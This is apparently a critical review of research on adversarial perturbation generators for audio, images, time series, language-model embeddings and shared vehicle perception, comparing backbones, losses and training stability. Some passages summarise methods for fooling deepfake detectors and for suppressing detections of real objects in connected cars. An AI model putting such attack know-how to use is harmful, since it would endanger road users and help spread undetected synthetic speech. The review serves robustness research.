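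The 24-fold speed-up over other generators claimed in the abstract applies only to LibriSpeech, where the rounded times in the table give about 23-fold. The speed-up over FAPG was about 2.3-fold on Speech Commands, 1.7-fold on DCASE2019 and 1.2-fold on UrbanSound8K. The timings are also hard to interpret because FAPG and the codec method both took longer on one-second words than on ten-second street scenes, although longer recordings require more computation. The experiments ran on two models of graphics card, which may explain some of this.

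### Limits in different units

There is no sign that the perturbations in these tests were similar in size. Bhattacharya and colleagues let FGSM and PGD change each waveform sample by up to 0.01, while the codec method could change each latent value by up to 2. A latent change of 2 doesn't correspond to any fixed change in the waveform, because its effect depends on how the decoder combines it with the other latent values. They give no limit for FAPG or the conditional GAN.

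The same difficulty arises between waveforms and spectrograms. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) measured attacks in both and found that some attacks that limited only the waveform perturbation greatly changed the spectrogram. One solution is to measure the finished audio. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) matched latent and waveform attacks by SNR, and the latent attack still survived most ordinary audio compression much better than the waveform attack.

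Bhattacharya and colleagues describe their results as high quality but report no SNR, PESQ score or listening test, so their perturbations may be quieter than FAPG's or much louder. They also don't report how the victim models perform on clean recordings that have passed through the codec. The decoder doesn't rebuild a recording exactly, and its errors could account for some of the untargeted success.

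The iterative attacks were run with weak settings. PGD took ten steps, each as large as the entire budget, which made fine adjustments impossible. The Carlini-Wagner attack ran for only 50 steps, whereas Carlini and Wagner used 10,000 per search round on images. It still beat the codec method on targeted DCASE2019, scoring 96.65%.

Even at equal loudness, the results wouldn't show why the codec method did better, because it differs from FAPG in its working space, layers and loss. Training the same plain network with the same loss on the waveform would test the working space, and training the codec version without the margin term would test part of the loss. Bhattacharya and colleagues ran neither experiment. All their tests were white-box. They call the perturbations "highly transferable", but leave tests on unseen models to future work.

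### The same attack in three working spaces

Huang and Toda (2026), in *Attacking UTMOS*, came closer to isolating the working space, although they optimised each recording separately and trained no generator. They attacked UTMOS, a model that predicts how listeners would rate speech quality on a scale from 1 to 5. In one attack, they tried to lower the predicted score while keeping the speech pleasant to listen to.

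They ran this attack for 50 steps on 30 LibriSpeech recordings, using the same form of loss in three spaces: the waveform, a mel spectrogram that the HiFi-GAN network turns back into sound, and the latents of EnCodec, another neural codec. Fourteen people then rated ten samples of each kind. For each space, the table shows the stronger of the two settings the raters heard.

| Version | UTMOS score | Listeners' rating |
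|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 4.30 | 4.46 |
| Random noise added to the waveform | 2.51 | 2.01 |
| Waveform attack | 1.50 | 2.69 |
| Mel spectrogram attack | 1.35 | 1.96 |
| EnCodec latent attack | 1.36 | 3.11 |

The latent attack lowered the UTMOS score slightly more than the waveform attack did, and listeners rated its speech 0.42 points higher. This supports the idea that a codec's latents are a good place to make perturbations. But the speech still sounded clearly worse than the originals, so the attack wasn't imperceptible.

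The mel spectrogram attack counts against a more general version of the argument, that using a trained network as the last step guarantees a subtle attack. HiFi-GAN also learned to produce speech, yet listeners liked its output less than the directly altered waveforms.

The waveform attack may have done worse because its step size was too large. The optimiser that Huang and Toda used moves each value by roughly the full learning rate in its first step, and that rate was 0.01 for the waveform. Random noise of about that size lowered the listeners' rating to 2.01. In the run they examined, the waveform attack added severe noise in its first step and only partly recovered. A smaller step might have narrowed the gap.

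### Latents of an image autoencoder

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to images, altering photographs through the latents of the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It also trains no perturbation generator, instead optimising each image for 150 steps, which takes about 38 seconds. It can therefore show whether latents suit an attack, but not whether a plain network could learn to produce the perturbations in one pass.

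The loss raises a surrogate classifier's error, averaged over random resizing and cropping. A penalty applies to any pixel value that changes by more than 16 out of 255. Every ten steps, the attack also smooths the latent perturbation to remove small artefacts. The table shows what happened when Shaar and colleagues removed parts of the method. Success is averaged over nine classifiers, including the surrogate. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is higher when an image is closer to the original.

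| Version | Average success | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding only | 10.2% | 25.98 dB |
| Latent optimisation only | 96.8% | 19.87 dB |
| With random resizing and cropping | 98.1% | 19.31 dB |
| With smoothing | 82.0% | 22.98 dB |
| Full method | 89.9% | 22.26 dB |

The first row is the control that the codec study lacks. Passing the photographs through the autoencoder fooled few classifiers, so nearly all the success came from the optimisation. The result doesn't apply to DAC, which is a different network, but the same test would be easy to run on audio.

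Optimising the latents without the other parts already gave 96.8%, so this attack doesn't need an elaborate loss to succeed. The random transformations added little, and smoothing improved the images but weakened the attack.

On the eight classifiers other than the surrogate, the full method averaged 88.7%, compared with 82.2% for the best of seven rival attacks. The lead came entirely from Transformer classifiers, and two rivals did better on the convolutional ones. Shaar and colleagues attribute the advantage on Transformers to the perturbations' low frequencies, which they think affect features that different architectures share. The method also led against five defences, including networks that try to clean the image first. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that a simple filter removes high-frequency perturbations.

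However, the rival attack had a much higher PSNR, at 26.88 dB, than the latent attack's average of 22.26 dB, which means that the latent attack had nearly three times the squared error. The latent attack also exceeded its nominal limit, because the PSNR could not fall below 24.05 dB if no pixel value moved by more than 16 out of 255. Changing the limit from 4 to 32 barely affected success, which stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%, so the penalty was evidently too weak to enforce the limit.

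PSNR is an imperfect guide to what people notice. In a small study, eight participants judged 19.0% of the latent attack's images to be originals, compared with 11.5% and 19.2% for two pixel-based attacks and 91.5% for clean photographs. The extra distortion didn't make the latent attack more noticeable than those two, but people still spotted most of the altered images. As in the codec study, no version applied the same loss directly to the pixels, so it's unclear how much the latents contributed.

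### Perturbing a language model's embeddings

*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) uses a perturbation generator to correct test scores, not to attack a model. Benchmark questions sometimes appear in a language model's training data, which inflates its scores. The paper's method, DeconIEP, is meant to restore the answers the model would have given without the leak.

A word can't change by a small amount, so the generator works on embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text inside the model. It limits each change with a scaled tanh, as GENADA does for time series. The loss pulls the model's output probabilities towards those of an earlier version that had less exposure to the benchmark.

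In one test, a version of Llama 3 trained on leaked questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, answered 98.6% of them correctly. DeconIEP lowered its score to 53.6%, compared with 47.4% for a version trained without the leaked questions. It worked less well on leaked questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, where it lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 74.1%, compared with 57.6% for the version trained without them.

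Chai and colleagues write that their main results are "not intended to depend on a sophisticated generator architecture", and they credit the loss and the bounded change to the embeddings instead. They didn't compare architectures, so this describes only the design's aim. Their generator is a four-layer Transformer, which isn't especially small. Llama 3 8B represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and at that width the attention matrices in four standard layers hold about 268 million weights.

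With the same generator design, raising the perturbation budget from 0.00001 to 0.01 cut the remaining gap to the clean model on TruthfulQA from 51.2 points to 2.2. At the largest budget, the model's accuracy on an unrelated benchmark changed by 6.2 points. The size of the permitted change can therefore determine whether a generator of this kind works at all.

### Changing only the loss

Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026) tested the loss more directly in *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*. They kept the design of an existing vocoder, a network that turns spectrograms into speech, and trained it further with an added loss term that rewards speech a deepfake detector classifies as real. The vocoder produces synthetic speech from scratch, so it isn't a perturbation generator in the usual sense.

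The equal error rate of the detector used in training rose from 5.8% to 39.05%, where 50% is chance. For a detector not used in training, it rose from 0.85% to 21.09%. The vocoder had the same layers before and after, so a better backbone can't explain the change.

The added loss term may not explain the whole increase either. The detectors had learned to recognise synthetic speech from the original vocoder's output, so any further training of the vocoder could have made its speech less familiar to them. Training a second vocoder for just as long without the added term would show how much of the increase came from that term.

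## Comparing backbones on time series and other signals

Cui and colleagues varied the loss on a fixed network. To find out whether the backbone matters, researchers need to vary the network while keeping the task and loss fixed, but few have done this. Phan and colleagues did it with two backbones on photographs, where the U-Net beat the ResNet generator by five or six points. In GENADA, Baronov and colleagues compared five backbones on time series.

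### Five backbones and three datasets

The data come from the UCR archive, a public collection of time series that researchers use to compare classifiers. All three datasets have two classes.

| Dataset | What it records | Points per series | Training series | Test series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | Household electricity use in warm or cold months | 144 | 180 | 180 |
| GunPoint | Hand position of an actor drawing a gun or pointing a finger | 150 | 50 | 150 |
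| Strawberry | Light spectra of fruit purees, strawberry or not | 235 | 613 | 370 |

The victim models were an LSTM, a residual CNN and PatchTST. Baronov and colleagues built generators from the same three designs and from two others, an attention-based RNN and S4:

- An LSTM reads the series one point at a time and uses learned gates to decide what to keep in memory.
- A residual CNN is a stack of one-dimensional convolutions with residual connections.
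- An attention-based RNN also reads point by point, but adds an attention layer that weighs information from different time steps.
- PatchTST is a Transformer that cuts the series into short segments, called patches, and treats each patch as one position. With patches of 16 points, a series of 144 points becomes nine positions, so self-attention compares 81 pairs instead of 20,736.
- S4 is a state-space model, which updates a hidden state at every point by a linear rule and computes its output from that state. The rule has a special structure that helps the state retain information over long stretches and lets the network process the whole series at once, as a single long convolution.

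None of the five backbones that GENADA compares on time series is a U-Net, and its residual CNN comes from a time-series classifier rather than from the encoder-decoders used for images. The comparison therefore omits the two backbones that image attacks use most.

### One pass, several passes or a copied attack

The single-step attack follows the basic training loop, with one pass per series. The iterative attack runs the same generator T times, each time on the series as altered so far, so later passes can correct earlier ones. Each pass changes a point by at most ε/T, which is 0.02 for an ε of 0.3 and 15 passes.

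The distilled attack trains the generator to copy stored perturbations from iterative FGSM, which Baronov and colleagues call the teacher. The loss for each series is

L = ‖δ_S − δ_T‖² + α‖δ_S‖²,

where δ_S is the generator's perturbation, δ_T is the teacher's and α sets an optional penalty on size. Unlike the other two versions, the distilled generator keeps its tanh output when it attacks, because the teacher's perturbations contain intermediate values. Suppose it takes ten steps of 0.03, and at one point in the series seven steps go up and three go down. The total change is 0.12, but the sign function could only output 0.3 or −0.3.

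S4 generators had higher fooling rates than their teacher on two of the three Strawberry victims. Baronov and colleagues note that a perfect copy can't do this. The generators must therefore have been imperfect copies that happened to work better, which is possible because the loss measures only how closely the perturbations match the teacher's, not whether they fool the victim.

### The ranking and its missing numbers

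Baronov and colleagues report a consistent ranking across the attacks, with PatchTST and S4 first, the attention-based RNN next, and the LSTM and residual CNN last. PatchTST was the most reliable for the single-step and iterative attacks, and S4 was the best distilled generator on the larger datasets.

This is direct evidence that the backbone affects the attack when the task and loss stay the same. However, the paper ranks the backbones without reporting their individual scores. The main table lists only the best fooling rate among the generators for each attack and victim, without identifying the generator that achieved it. The appendix contains a proof and some plots of example perturbations, but no scores for individual backbones and no parameter counts. Readers therefore can't tell how large the gap is between PatchTST and the residual CNN.

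The published fooling rates do show how well the best generators performed against gradient attacks.

| Dataset | Victim | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Single-step generator | Iterative generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| | PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
| | Residual CNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
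| | PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
| | Residual CNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| | PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| | Residual CNN | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

Iterative FGSM had the highest rate in six of the nine cases, and a generator did in the other three. On average, iterative FGSM reached 79.9%, the iterative generator 73.7%, the single-step generator 70.8% and plain FGSM 47.5%. The generators came fairly close to iterative FGSM, which is slower, and did much better than plain FGSM.

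The largest win for a generator was on PowerCons with the LSTM victim, where the iterative generator reached 67.4% and iterative FGSM only 11.3%. But iterative FGSM had probably failed there, since its ten steps did worse than plain FGSM's single step (36.1%), which makes the win less impressive. On GunPoint with the residual CNN victim, the iterative generator reached 77.3%, below both the single-step generator (87.3%) and iterative FGSM (98.9%). Extra passes through the generator helped in only four of the nine cases.

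Small differences in this table may not mean much. The single-step generator's lead of 0.4 points on Strawberry with the residual CNN victim amounts to one or two series. At a fooling rate of 80%, the standard error on GunPoint's 150 test series is about three points. The comparison also favours the generators if Baronov and colleagues used the test series to pick the best of several. Some of the rates don't match a whole number of series, since 98.9% of 150 is 148.35. They may be averages over batches or several runs, but the paper doesn't describe repeated runs or report how much results varied.

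The perturbations were also large. If normalising gave each series a variance of 1, moving every point by 0.3, the smallest budget used, would give an SNR of about 10 dB, much lower than in most of the attacks on speech. Without a random-noise baseline, we can't tell how many predictions noise of the same size would have changed. Size alone wasn't always enough, because FGSM moved every point by the full ε and still changed only 6.4% of predictions for one GunPoint victim.

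### What the ranking could reflect

The ranking could be due to network size. When Wang and Yu widened their image generator without changing its design, the victim's accuracy fell by another 25 points. If the PatchTST generator had many more weights than the LSTM generator, the same effect could explain its lead. Training all five backbones at similar sizes would test this.

The amount of training data probably matters too. GunPoint has only 50 training series, and Baronov and colleagues found that the weaker distilled generators did much worse on it, while the best ones kept most of the teacher's fooling rate. S4 did best on datasets with more training data. The ranking may therefore partly reflect how well each design learns from few examples, and a larger dataset could change it.

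A third possibility is that a good generator needs information from the whole series. PatchTST and the attention-based RNN can relate distant points directly, and S4 is designed to carry information across long sequences. A residual CNN uses only a limited stretch around each point unless it is deep or uses dilation. This explanation fits the ranking, but it would be more convincing if a residual CNN with a wider receptive field matched the other backbones. On speech, Li and colleagues' five-layer attacker almost always succeeded with a receptive field of only 23 samples, so a wide one can't be necessary for every signal.

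The proof in GENADA's appendix doesn't help to choose between these explanations. It compares the victim's loss under the best possible perturbation with its loss under the generator's perturbation, and shows that the average gap is at most

(L/2)·η² + g²/(2μ).

In this formula, η is how far the generator's best achievable output can be from the best perturbation, and L bounds how quickly the gradient of the victim's loss can change. g is the size of the gradient left at the end of training, and μ describes how reliably a small g means training is nearly finished. A better backbone could have a smaller η or a larger μ. But the proof assumes the generator can make η arbitrarily small, which removes one of the main ways backbones could differ. The assumption is also doubtful, because the best perturbation can switch abruptly when the input changes slightly, and a continuous network can't match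 it everywhere near such a jump.

The ranking also covers a narrow kind of attack. Despite the paper's black-box framing, all three versions depend on the victim's gradients, the distilled one indirectly, through its teacher. Because the tasks have only two classes, the attacker has no choice of target, and earlier work on time series shows how much that choice can matter.

### Earlier generators for time series

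*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (2019) adapted image attacks to 85 UCR datasets, and GENADA takes its gradient baselines from that paper. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, adapted Baluja and Fischer's image generators to time series. They kept the loss that raises the target class just above the others, but gave the generator a second input, the gradient of the target class's probability with respect to the series. The generator therefore receives the information that FGSM uses, and the attacker has to compute a new gradient for every series.

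One of the classifiers that Karim and colleagues attacked has no gradients. It gives each series the label of the most similar training series, after stretching and compressing time to align the two. Karim and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to imitate this classifier, then trained the generator against that network. They used the same method for black-box attacks on a convolutional classifier, training the imitating network only on the classifier's predicted labels.

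Karim and colleagues report successful attacks on all 42 datasets they tried, but a single adversarial series could count as success. On the Trace dataset, three of the four attacks found no adversarial examples and the fourth found one. When they chose a different target class, the fourth attack found 37.

Harford, Karim and Darabi (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series*, used the same approach on 18 datasets with between 2 and 28 channels. The target class again had a large effect on the number of adversarial examples. On AtrialFibrillation, a set of heart recordings with 15 test series, the white-box attack on the convolutional victim produced one adversarial example for one target and 13 for another. A fair comparison of backbones on such data would have to average over several targets.

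Both papers report counts of adversarial examples instead of success rates. Harford and colleagues list the size of each test set, but their counts don't fit the procedure they describe. They say they split each test set in half. ArticularyWordRecognition has 300 test series, so each half should contain 150, but the table reports 223 adversarial examples. Dividing the counts by the test set sizes therefore wouldn't give reliable success rates.

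Neither paper compares generators. Karim and colleagues specify the layers of the victim and the imitation network but not those of the generator, so a later study would struggle to compare its backbone with theirs. The two papers do show that a training method from image work can produce adversarial examples for many kinds of sensor data. Later papers borrowed more from image work. *Generating Adversarial Samples on Multivariate Time Series using Variational Autoencoders* (2021) combined the gradient-fed generator with autoencoders, and *An Adversarial Attack Method for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2025) applied the AdvGAN framework.

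### A U-Net for features shared between cars

Connected cars and roadside units can share what their sensors detect, so that a car can react to a pedestrian it can't see. Each participant broadcasts a feature map, a top-down grid of the scene with many numbers in each cell. The receiving car combines the maps and looks for objects. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes HetPoison, an attack in which one malicious participant alters its map so that the receiving car misses real objects.

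The generator is a U-Net with three residual blocks in the middle and about 5.1 million parameters. It takes the attacker's map, the receiver's map and a combined map from the other participants, and uses a scaled tanh to limit each change. A U-Net is a natural choice because the map is a two-dimensional grid of positions, which makes it much more like an image than a waveform is.

HetPoison was tested on five systems that combine maps from different kinds of sensors. The table shows average precision, a detection score from 0 to 1, in simulated traffic. A lower score means a stronger attack. Adam-PGD is an iterative attack that uses 500 gradients per frame.

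| System | No attack | Random noise | Adam-PGD | U-Net trained on each frame | HetPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 0.866 | 0.744 | 0.271 | 0.217 | 0.201 |
| STAMP | 0.899 | 0.716 | 0.133 | 0.082 | 0.063 |
| CodeFilling | 0.876 | 0.873 | 0.801 | 0.710 | 0.706 |
| GenComm | 0.880 | 0.877 | 0.369 | 0.350 | 0.776 |
| UniTrans | 0.882 | 0.866 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.131 |

HetPoison beat Adam-PGD on the first three systems and lost on the other two. It took 2 milliseconds per frame, while Adam-PGD took between 2.3 and 28.6 seconds on these systems.

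The column for the U-Net trained on each frame is the most useful for judging the architecture, because this attack uses the same labels and main loss as Adam-PGD and also takes 500 steps per frame. But Adam-PGD adjusts every number in the perturbation separately, while the U-Net attack adjusts the weights of a network that outputs the perturbation. Using the U-Net made the attack clearly stronger on HEAL, STAMP and CodeFilling, but made little difference on GenComm and UniTrans.

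Wang, Liu and colleagues traced this to how the detectors process the map. In HEAL, STAMP and CodeFilling, the detector makes its prediction for each cell almost independently, and the attack loss counts only the cells assigned to real objects. Gradients therefore reach less than 1% of the numbers in the attacker's map. Adam-PGD suppresses detections in those cells, but the neighbouring cells can still detect the same object. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so what the U-Net learns to do in one cell also affects its neighbours. Keeping only the changes that gradients could reach weakened HetPoison and raised average precision on HEAL from 0.201 to 0.326. In GenComm and UniTrans, gradients reach the whole map, so a U-Net adds less to a separate search.

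This is good evidence that a convolutional network can help even when the loss stays the same. But the network may be compensating for a loss that ignores neighbouring cells. Wang, Liu and colleagues tried a logit-based loss, which didn't help Adam-PGD, but it covered the same cells as the original loss. A loss that included the neighbours might give Adam-PGD much of the same advantage.

The choice of U-Net is less well tested, because no ablation replaced it with another type of backbone. Halving or doubling its width changed average precision by at most 0.005 on HEAL, STAMP and CodeFilling, averaged over three training runs. This differs sharply from Wang and Yu's result, perhaps because even the narrow U-Net was large enough for the task. Other ablations changed the inputs, the amount of training data and the discriminator. Removing the discriminator barely affected the attack on those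 three systems, but it weakened the attack against one defence that looks for unusual features. Under that defence, the share of detected objects that HetPoison removed on STAMP fell from 32.5% to 2.0%.

### Synthetic skeletons

Movement data provide even less evidence about backbones. *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (Zalameda, Witherow and colleagues, 2026) first appeared at a conference in 2023, so it predates the other 2026 work. It uses a classifier that identifies nine people by how they walk. Each sample gives the three-dimensional positions of 13 joints in three frames, or 117 numbers.

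Zalameda and colleagues use a generator that takes random noise and a person's label and produces a complete set of joint positions. It doesn't alter a real recording, so it isn't a perturbation generator in the usual sense. They start with a generator that already makes ordinary synthetic skeletons and keep a frozen copy of it. They then train the generator to lower the classifier's accuracy while staying close to the frozen copy's output, giving closeness twice as much weight as lowering accuracy.

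Zalameda and colleagues added the generated skeletons to the classifier's training data to make the classifier harder to attack. For a classifier already trained on ordinary synthetic skeletons, this lowered FGSM's success rate by 5.4 percentage points and PGD's by 6.1. Its accuracy on real test data hardly changed, at 72.7% compared with 72.2%. They tested only one generator design and don't report how often its skeletons fooled the classifier.

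## Which generators train reliably

Published success rates come from training runs that worked. Few papers on attack generators report failed runs or show how much results vary when a run is repeated. Designers often add techniques to stabilize training but rarely test each one separately.

### Four kinds of failure

Training diverges when the loss grows or swings widely instead of settling. A large weight update can produce a large perturbation and a large gradient, which makes the next update even larger. This failure is easy to spot because the loss curve rises or the numbers overflow.

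In mode collapse, a generator gives nearly the same output whatever its input. This is a failure in a network meant to produce varied pictures, but an attack may still work. Baluja and Fischer's perturbation networks produced nearly the same pattern for every photograph with a given target, and still fooled the classifier on many of them. Collapse is more harmful when one generator serves many targets. If the generator ignores which of 251 speakers the attacker chose, and its fixed output always resembles the same one, it succeeds on about 0.4% of targets.

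One loss can also outweigh another. Suppose the distance loss is 2,000 and the attack loss is 2. A 1% fall in the distance loss then lowers the total by 20, ten times as much as reducing the attack loss to zero. The generator may learn to output almost nothing while the total loss keeps falling.

The last failure, results that vary with the random seed, appears only when researchers repeat the run. The seed sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training data. If two runs of one design differ by five points, a three-point gap between single runs of two designs is very little evidence that one design is better.

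### Why a discriminator makes training harder

When the victim model is frozen, the generator's loss is a fixed function of the generator's weights. Training on batches adds noise, but small enough steps should still lower the loss on average. If a discriminator is trained alongside the generator, the loss function changes while the generator is trained to minimise it.

*Voice Command Generation Using Progressive WaveGANs* (2019) describes the ordinary GAN as a two-player minimax game, in which one network tries to lower a quantity that the other tries to raise. In a toy version, the generator controls a number a, the discriminator controls b, and the quantity is ab. The game balances when both are zero. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, the new values are

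a′ = a − 0.1b and b′ = b + 0.1a.

The squared distance from the balance point, a² + b², then grows by exactly 1% per round. After 1,000 rounds the players are about 145 times as far from that point as when they began. A generator minimising the fixed loss a²/2 with the same step size would move a tenth of the way to zero each round. Real networks are more complicated, but this example shows that two players can each take sensible steps and still move away from a solution.

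An attack adds the victim model's loss to this game. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020) call their version a three-party game in *Targeted Speech Adversarial Example Generation With Generative Adversarial Network*. The generator makes a perturbation for a given clip and target label, and learns from both a discriminator and the speech classifier under attack. The classifier stays frozen, so only the generator and discriminator learn.

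The generator's two sources of gradient often conflict, because the discriminator's gradients push it to leave the clip unchanged while the classifier's push it to change the clip a lot. The loss weights set a compromise, which shifts as the discriminator improves. Wang and colleagues did train their speech GAN successfully, but they credit a carefully designed network, loss and training strategy, so the combination apparently needs care to work on speech.

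Other designs reduce the conflict. Yu and colleagues add the victim's loss to CC-GAN only in a second phase of training. In HetPoison, the attack on connected cars, Wang and colleagues give the attack loss 100 times the weight of the discriminator's term. At that ratio, the discriminator probably corrects the generator only mildly, so training stays close to the frozen-victim case.

### A conditional GAN that collapsed

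The clearest recorded failure is in the codec study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, who trained a conditional GAN on four audio tasks to compare with their own method. The GAN learned to attack spoken words, environmental sounds and street scenes, but on speaker verification it suffered mode collapse and they couldn't score it.

They had trained it with WGAN-GP, a method designed to make GANs more stable. The discriminator, here called a critic, gives each clip a score D and minimises

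D(altered) − D(real) + λ(‖∇D‖₂ − 1)².

The final term keeps the slope of the score close to 1, so the gradient reaching the generator neither vanishes nor explodes. It protects less against a collapsed perturbation. If the critic scores whole altered recordings, its inputs vary even when the generator adds the same noise to every one, because the clean recordings already differ.

Speaker verification differed from the other tasks in several ways that could have caused the collapse. The attacker specifies the target with a continuous voice vector instead of one of 10 to 35 class labels, and the loss depends on the angle between vectors. The baseline came from a 2021 attack on keyword spotting, so its design may not have suited speaker verification. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe the collapse in one sentence and report neither loss curves nor any other settings they tried.

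A GAN has been trained against a speaker recogniser, so one failed baseline doesn't show that GANs fail on speaker recognition, or on speech in general. In *Attacking Speaker Recognition With Deep Generative Models*, Cai, Doshi and Valle (2018) modified the Wasserstein GAN loss to use real speech from people other than the one being imitated, and reported both targeted and untargeted attacks. Their network synthesises speech from scratch rather than perturbing a recording.

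Bhattacharya and colleagues' own generator succeeded on the task where the GAN failed. Its lack of a discriminator may fully explain this, but it also works on codec latents and uses several stabilising devices, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

### Starting close to the clean input

A residual path helps gradients reach the early layers. If a network has ten blocks in a row and each multiplies the gradient by 0.5, about a thousandth of the gradient remains after all ten. With a residual connection around each block, the factor becomes 1.5 and the gradient grows about 58-fold. The path therefore prevents vanishing gradients but can contribute to exploding ones, which is one reason to scale the branches or start them near zero.

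A zero-initialised last layer makes the generator's first output zero, so training begins from the clean input. The victim model then receives realistic data from the first step, and a discriminator can't easily identify generated examples by loud random noise. Only the last layer learns in the first step, because its zero weights block the gradient to the earlier layers, which start learning after that update. Li and colleagues also zero-initialised the last layer of their five-layer speech attacker.

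The codec generator combines this device with a learned skip scale, α. Its perturbation is

δ = clip(G(z + e) + αz, −2, 2),

where z is the clean latent array and e represents the target. Bhattacharya and colleagues say that α stabilises the skip connection and that the zeroed layer guarantees a negligible first perturbation. The second claim depends on where α starts, which they don't specify. For a latent value of 1.5, an α of zero gives no change at all, whereas an α of 1 gives a change of 1.5 and doubles the value, even though G outputs zero.

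Self-attention GANs for images commonly use a related technique. The attention layer returns x + γA(x), where A(x) is the attention output and γ is a learned number that starts at zero. The network starts as an ordinary convolutional network and adds long-range connections as γ moves away from zero. This is less effective than zeroing the last layer at preventing a large perturbation on the first step, because the remaining layers can still produce one. Also, γ scales the attention output, whereas the codec generator's α scales the copy of the input. Wang and colleagues don't describe how the attention layer in their speaker attack is initialized, so it's unclear whether it benefited from this technique.

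The codec generator clamps both the perturbation and the altered latents, setting hard limits on their values to prevent exploding gradients. But a clamp has a slope of zero outside its range. If the generator outputs a change of 2.6 and the limit is 2, neither the attack loss nor the size penalty sends any gradient back through that entry, because both use the clamped value. The entry can then recover only if gradients from other entries change the weights they share with it. A tanh bound slows learning near the limit but does not stop it completely.

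### Keeping the updates useful

Averaged weights smooth out the noise between batches. The codec generator keeps a second copy of its weights and updates it after every step by

θ_avg ← βθ_avg + (1 − β)θ.

With β at 0.99, the copy reflects roughly the last 100 updates. If a weight keeps jumping between 0.9 and 1.1, its average stays near 1. Bhattacharya and colleagues use only the averaged copy to attack. But the average doesn't feed back into training, so it can't fix a generator that has diverged or collapsed, and it would follow the failing weights after a short delay.

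Rescaling the losses is meant to keep large ones from swamping small ones. In the self-attention speaker attack, the three losses differed by orders of magnitude, and Wang and colleagues point out that the total can look stable before the smallest one has settled. They therefore rescale the losses to similar sizes, but they don't give the rule. Losses of similar size can still affect training unequally, because training follows gradients. A loss of 1,000 that hardly changes with the weights has less effect than a loss of 1 that changes steeply.

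GENADA, the time-series attack, trains with tanh but attacks with the sign function. If the generator's raw output at one point in the series is 0.1, tanh changes that point by about 0.1ε in training, while the sign function changes it by the full ε in the attack. Even if the generator kept its output small because the point mattered little, the attack adds about ten times as much noise there as the training loss measured. The training curve therefore describes a somewhat different attack from the one Baronov and colleagues score.

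GENADA's iterative version also lengthens the attack gradually. It begins with three passes through the generator and adds one per epoch, so reaching a final length of 15 takes 12 increases. The gradient flows back through only the last three passes, which saves memory and avoids a long chain of multiplied gradients. The drawback is that the gradient leaves out how earlier passes affect later ones, although every pass uses the same weights.

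Baronov and colleagues expect this schedule to speed up training, but they don't compare it with training at full length from the start. The HetPoison study tests a different kind of gradual schedule. CodeFilling, one of the models it attacks, replaces each feature vector with an entry from a fixed codebook, a step with no useful gradient. The standard method uses the real codebook in the forward pass and an approximate gradient in the backward pass. Wang and colleagues also tried a soft blend of entries that hardened during training. Average precision under attack was 0.706 with the gradual schedule and 0.707 without it. Since a plausible schedule can make no difference, GENADA's needs its own test.

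### How long training takes

Wang and colleagues report that their self-attention generator reached a stable state in three epochs, or about three hours. They show no loss curves and describe no repeated runs. Baronov and colleagues report that all their attacks levelled off, typically within 10 to 100 epochs, again without curves or any measure of variation between runs.

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the datasets differ greatly in size, so the two figures don't show that the self-attention generator learns faster. The speaker attack's training set has 2,310 sentences, so three epochs cover 6,930 examples. Ten epochs on Strawberry, GENADA's largest dataset, cover 6,130. On GunPoint, all 50 training series fit into a single batch of 64, so 10 to 100 epochs amount to only 10 to 100 weight updates.

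A generator's training curve can also level off while its attacks mostly fail. On PowerCons with the LSTM victim, the best single-step GENADA generator reached a fooling rate of only 18.5%, yet the curve for that run could look stable.

### How much repeated runs differ

HetPoison provides the best evidence on random seeds. Wang and colleagues trained each version three times. Each run had 1,000 updates and took 6 to 16 minutes. The table gives the average precision of five victims under attack, with the standard deviation across the three runs. Lower precision means a stronger attack.

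| Version | HEAL | STAMP | CodeFilling | GenComm | UniTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.201 ± 0.000 | 0.062 ± 0.007 | 0.707 ± 0.001 | 0.769 ± 0.049 | 0.131 ± 0.023 |
| No discriminator | 0.202 ± 0.003 | 0.060 ± 0.000 | 0.708 ± 0.001 | 0.778 ± 0.082 | 0.135 ± 0.013 |
| Half width | 0.203 ± 0.001 | 0.066 ± 0.006 | 0.708 ± 0.001 | 0.734 ± 0.024 | 0.144 ± 0.025 |
| Double width | 0.199 ± 0.002 | 0.059 ± 0.001 | 0.707 ± 0.002 | 0.732 ± 0.026 | 0.132 ± 0.012 |

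The same generator design was much more consistent against HEAL than against GenComm. On GenComm, the full recipe lowered average precision by only 0.111, from 0.880, so the standard deviation of 0.049 is nearly half the attack's effect. A single run on GenComm could therefore make the attack look useful or almost worthless.

Wang and colleagues attribute the variation to the random process GenComm uses to rebuild the shared features. When they averaged the loss over four random draws per update, the deviation stayed high at the standard budget, at 0.067, but fell from 0.031 to 0.011 at a larger budget. So the randomness may be only part of the cause.

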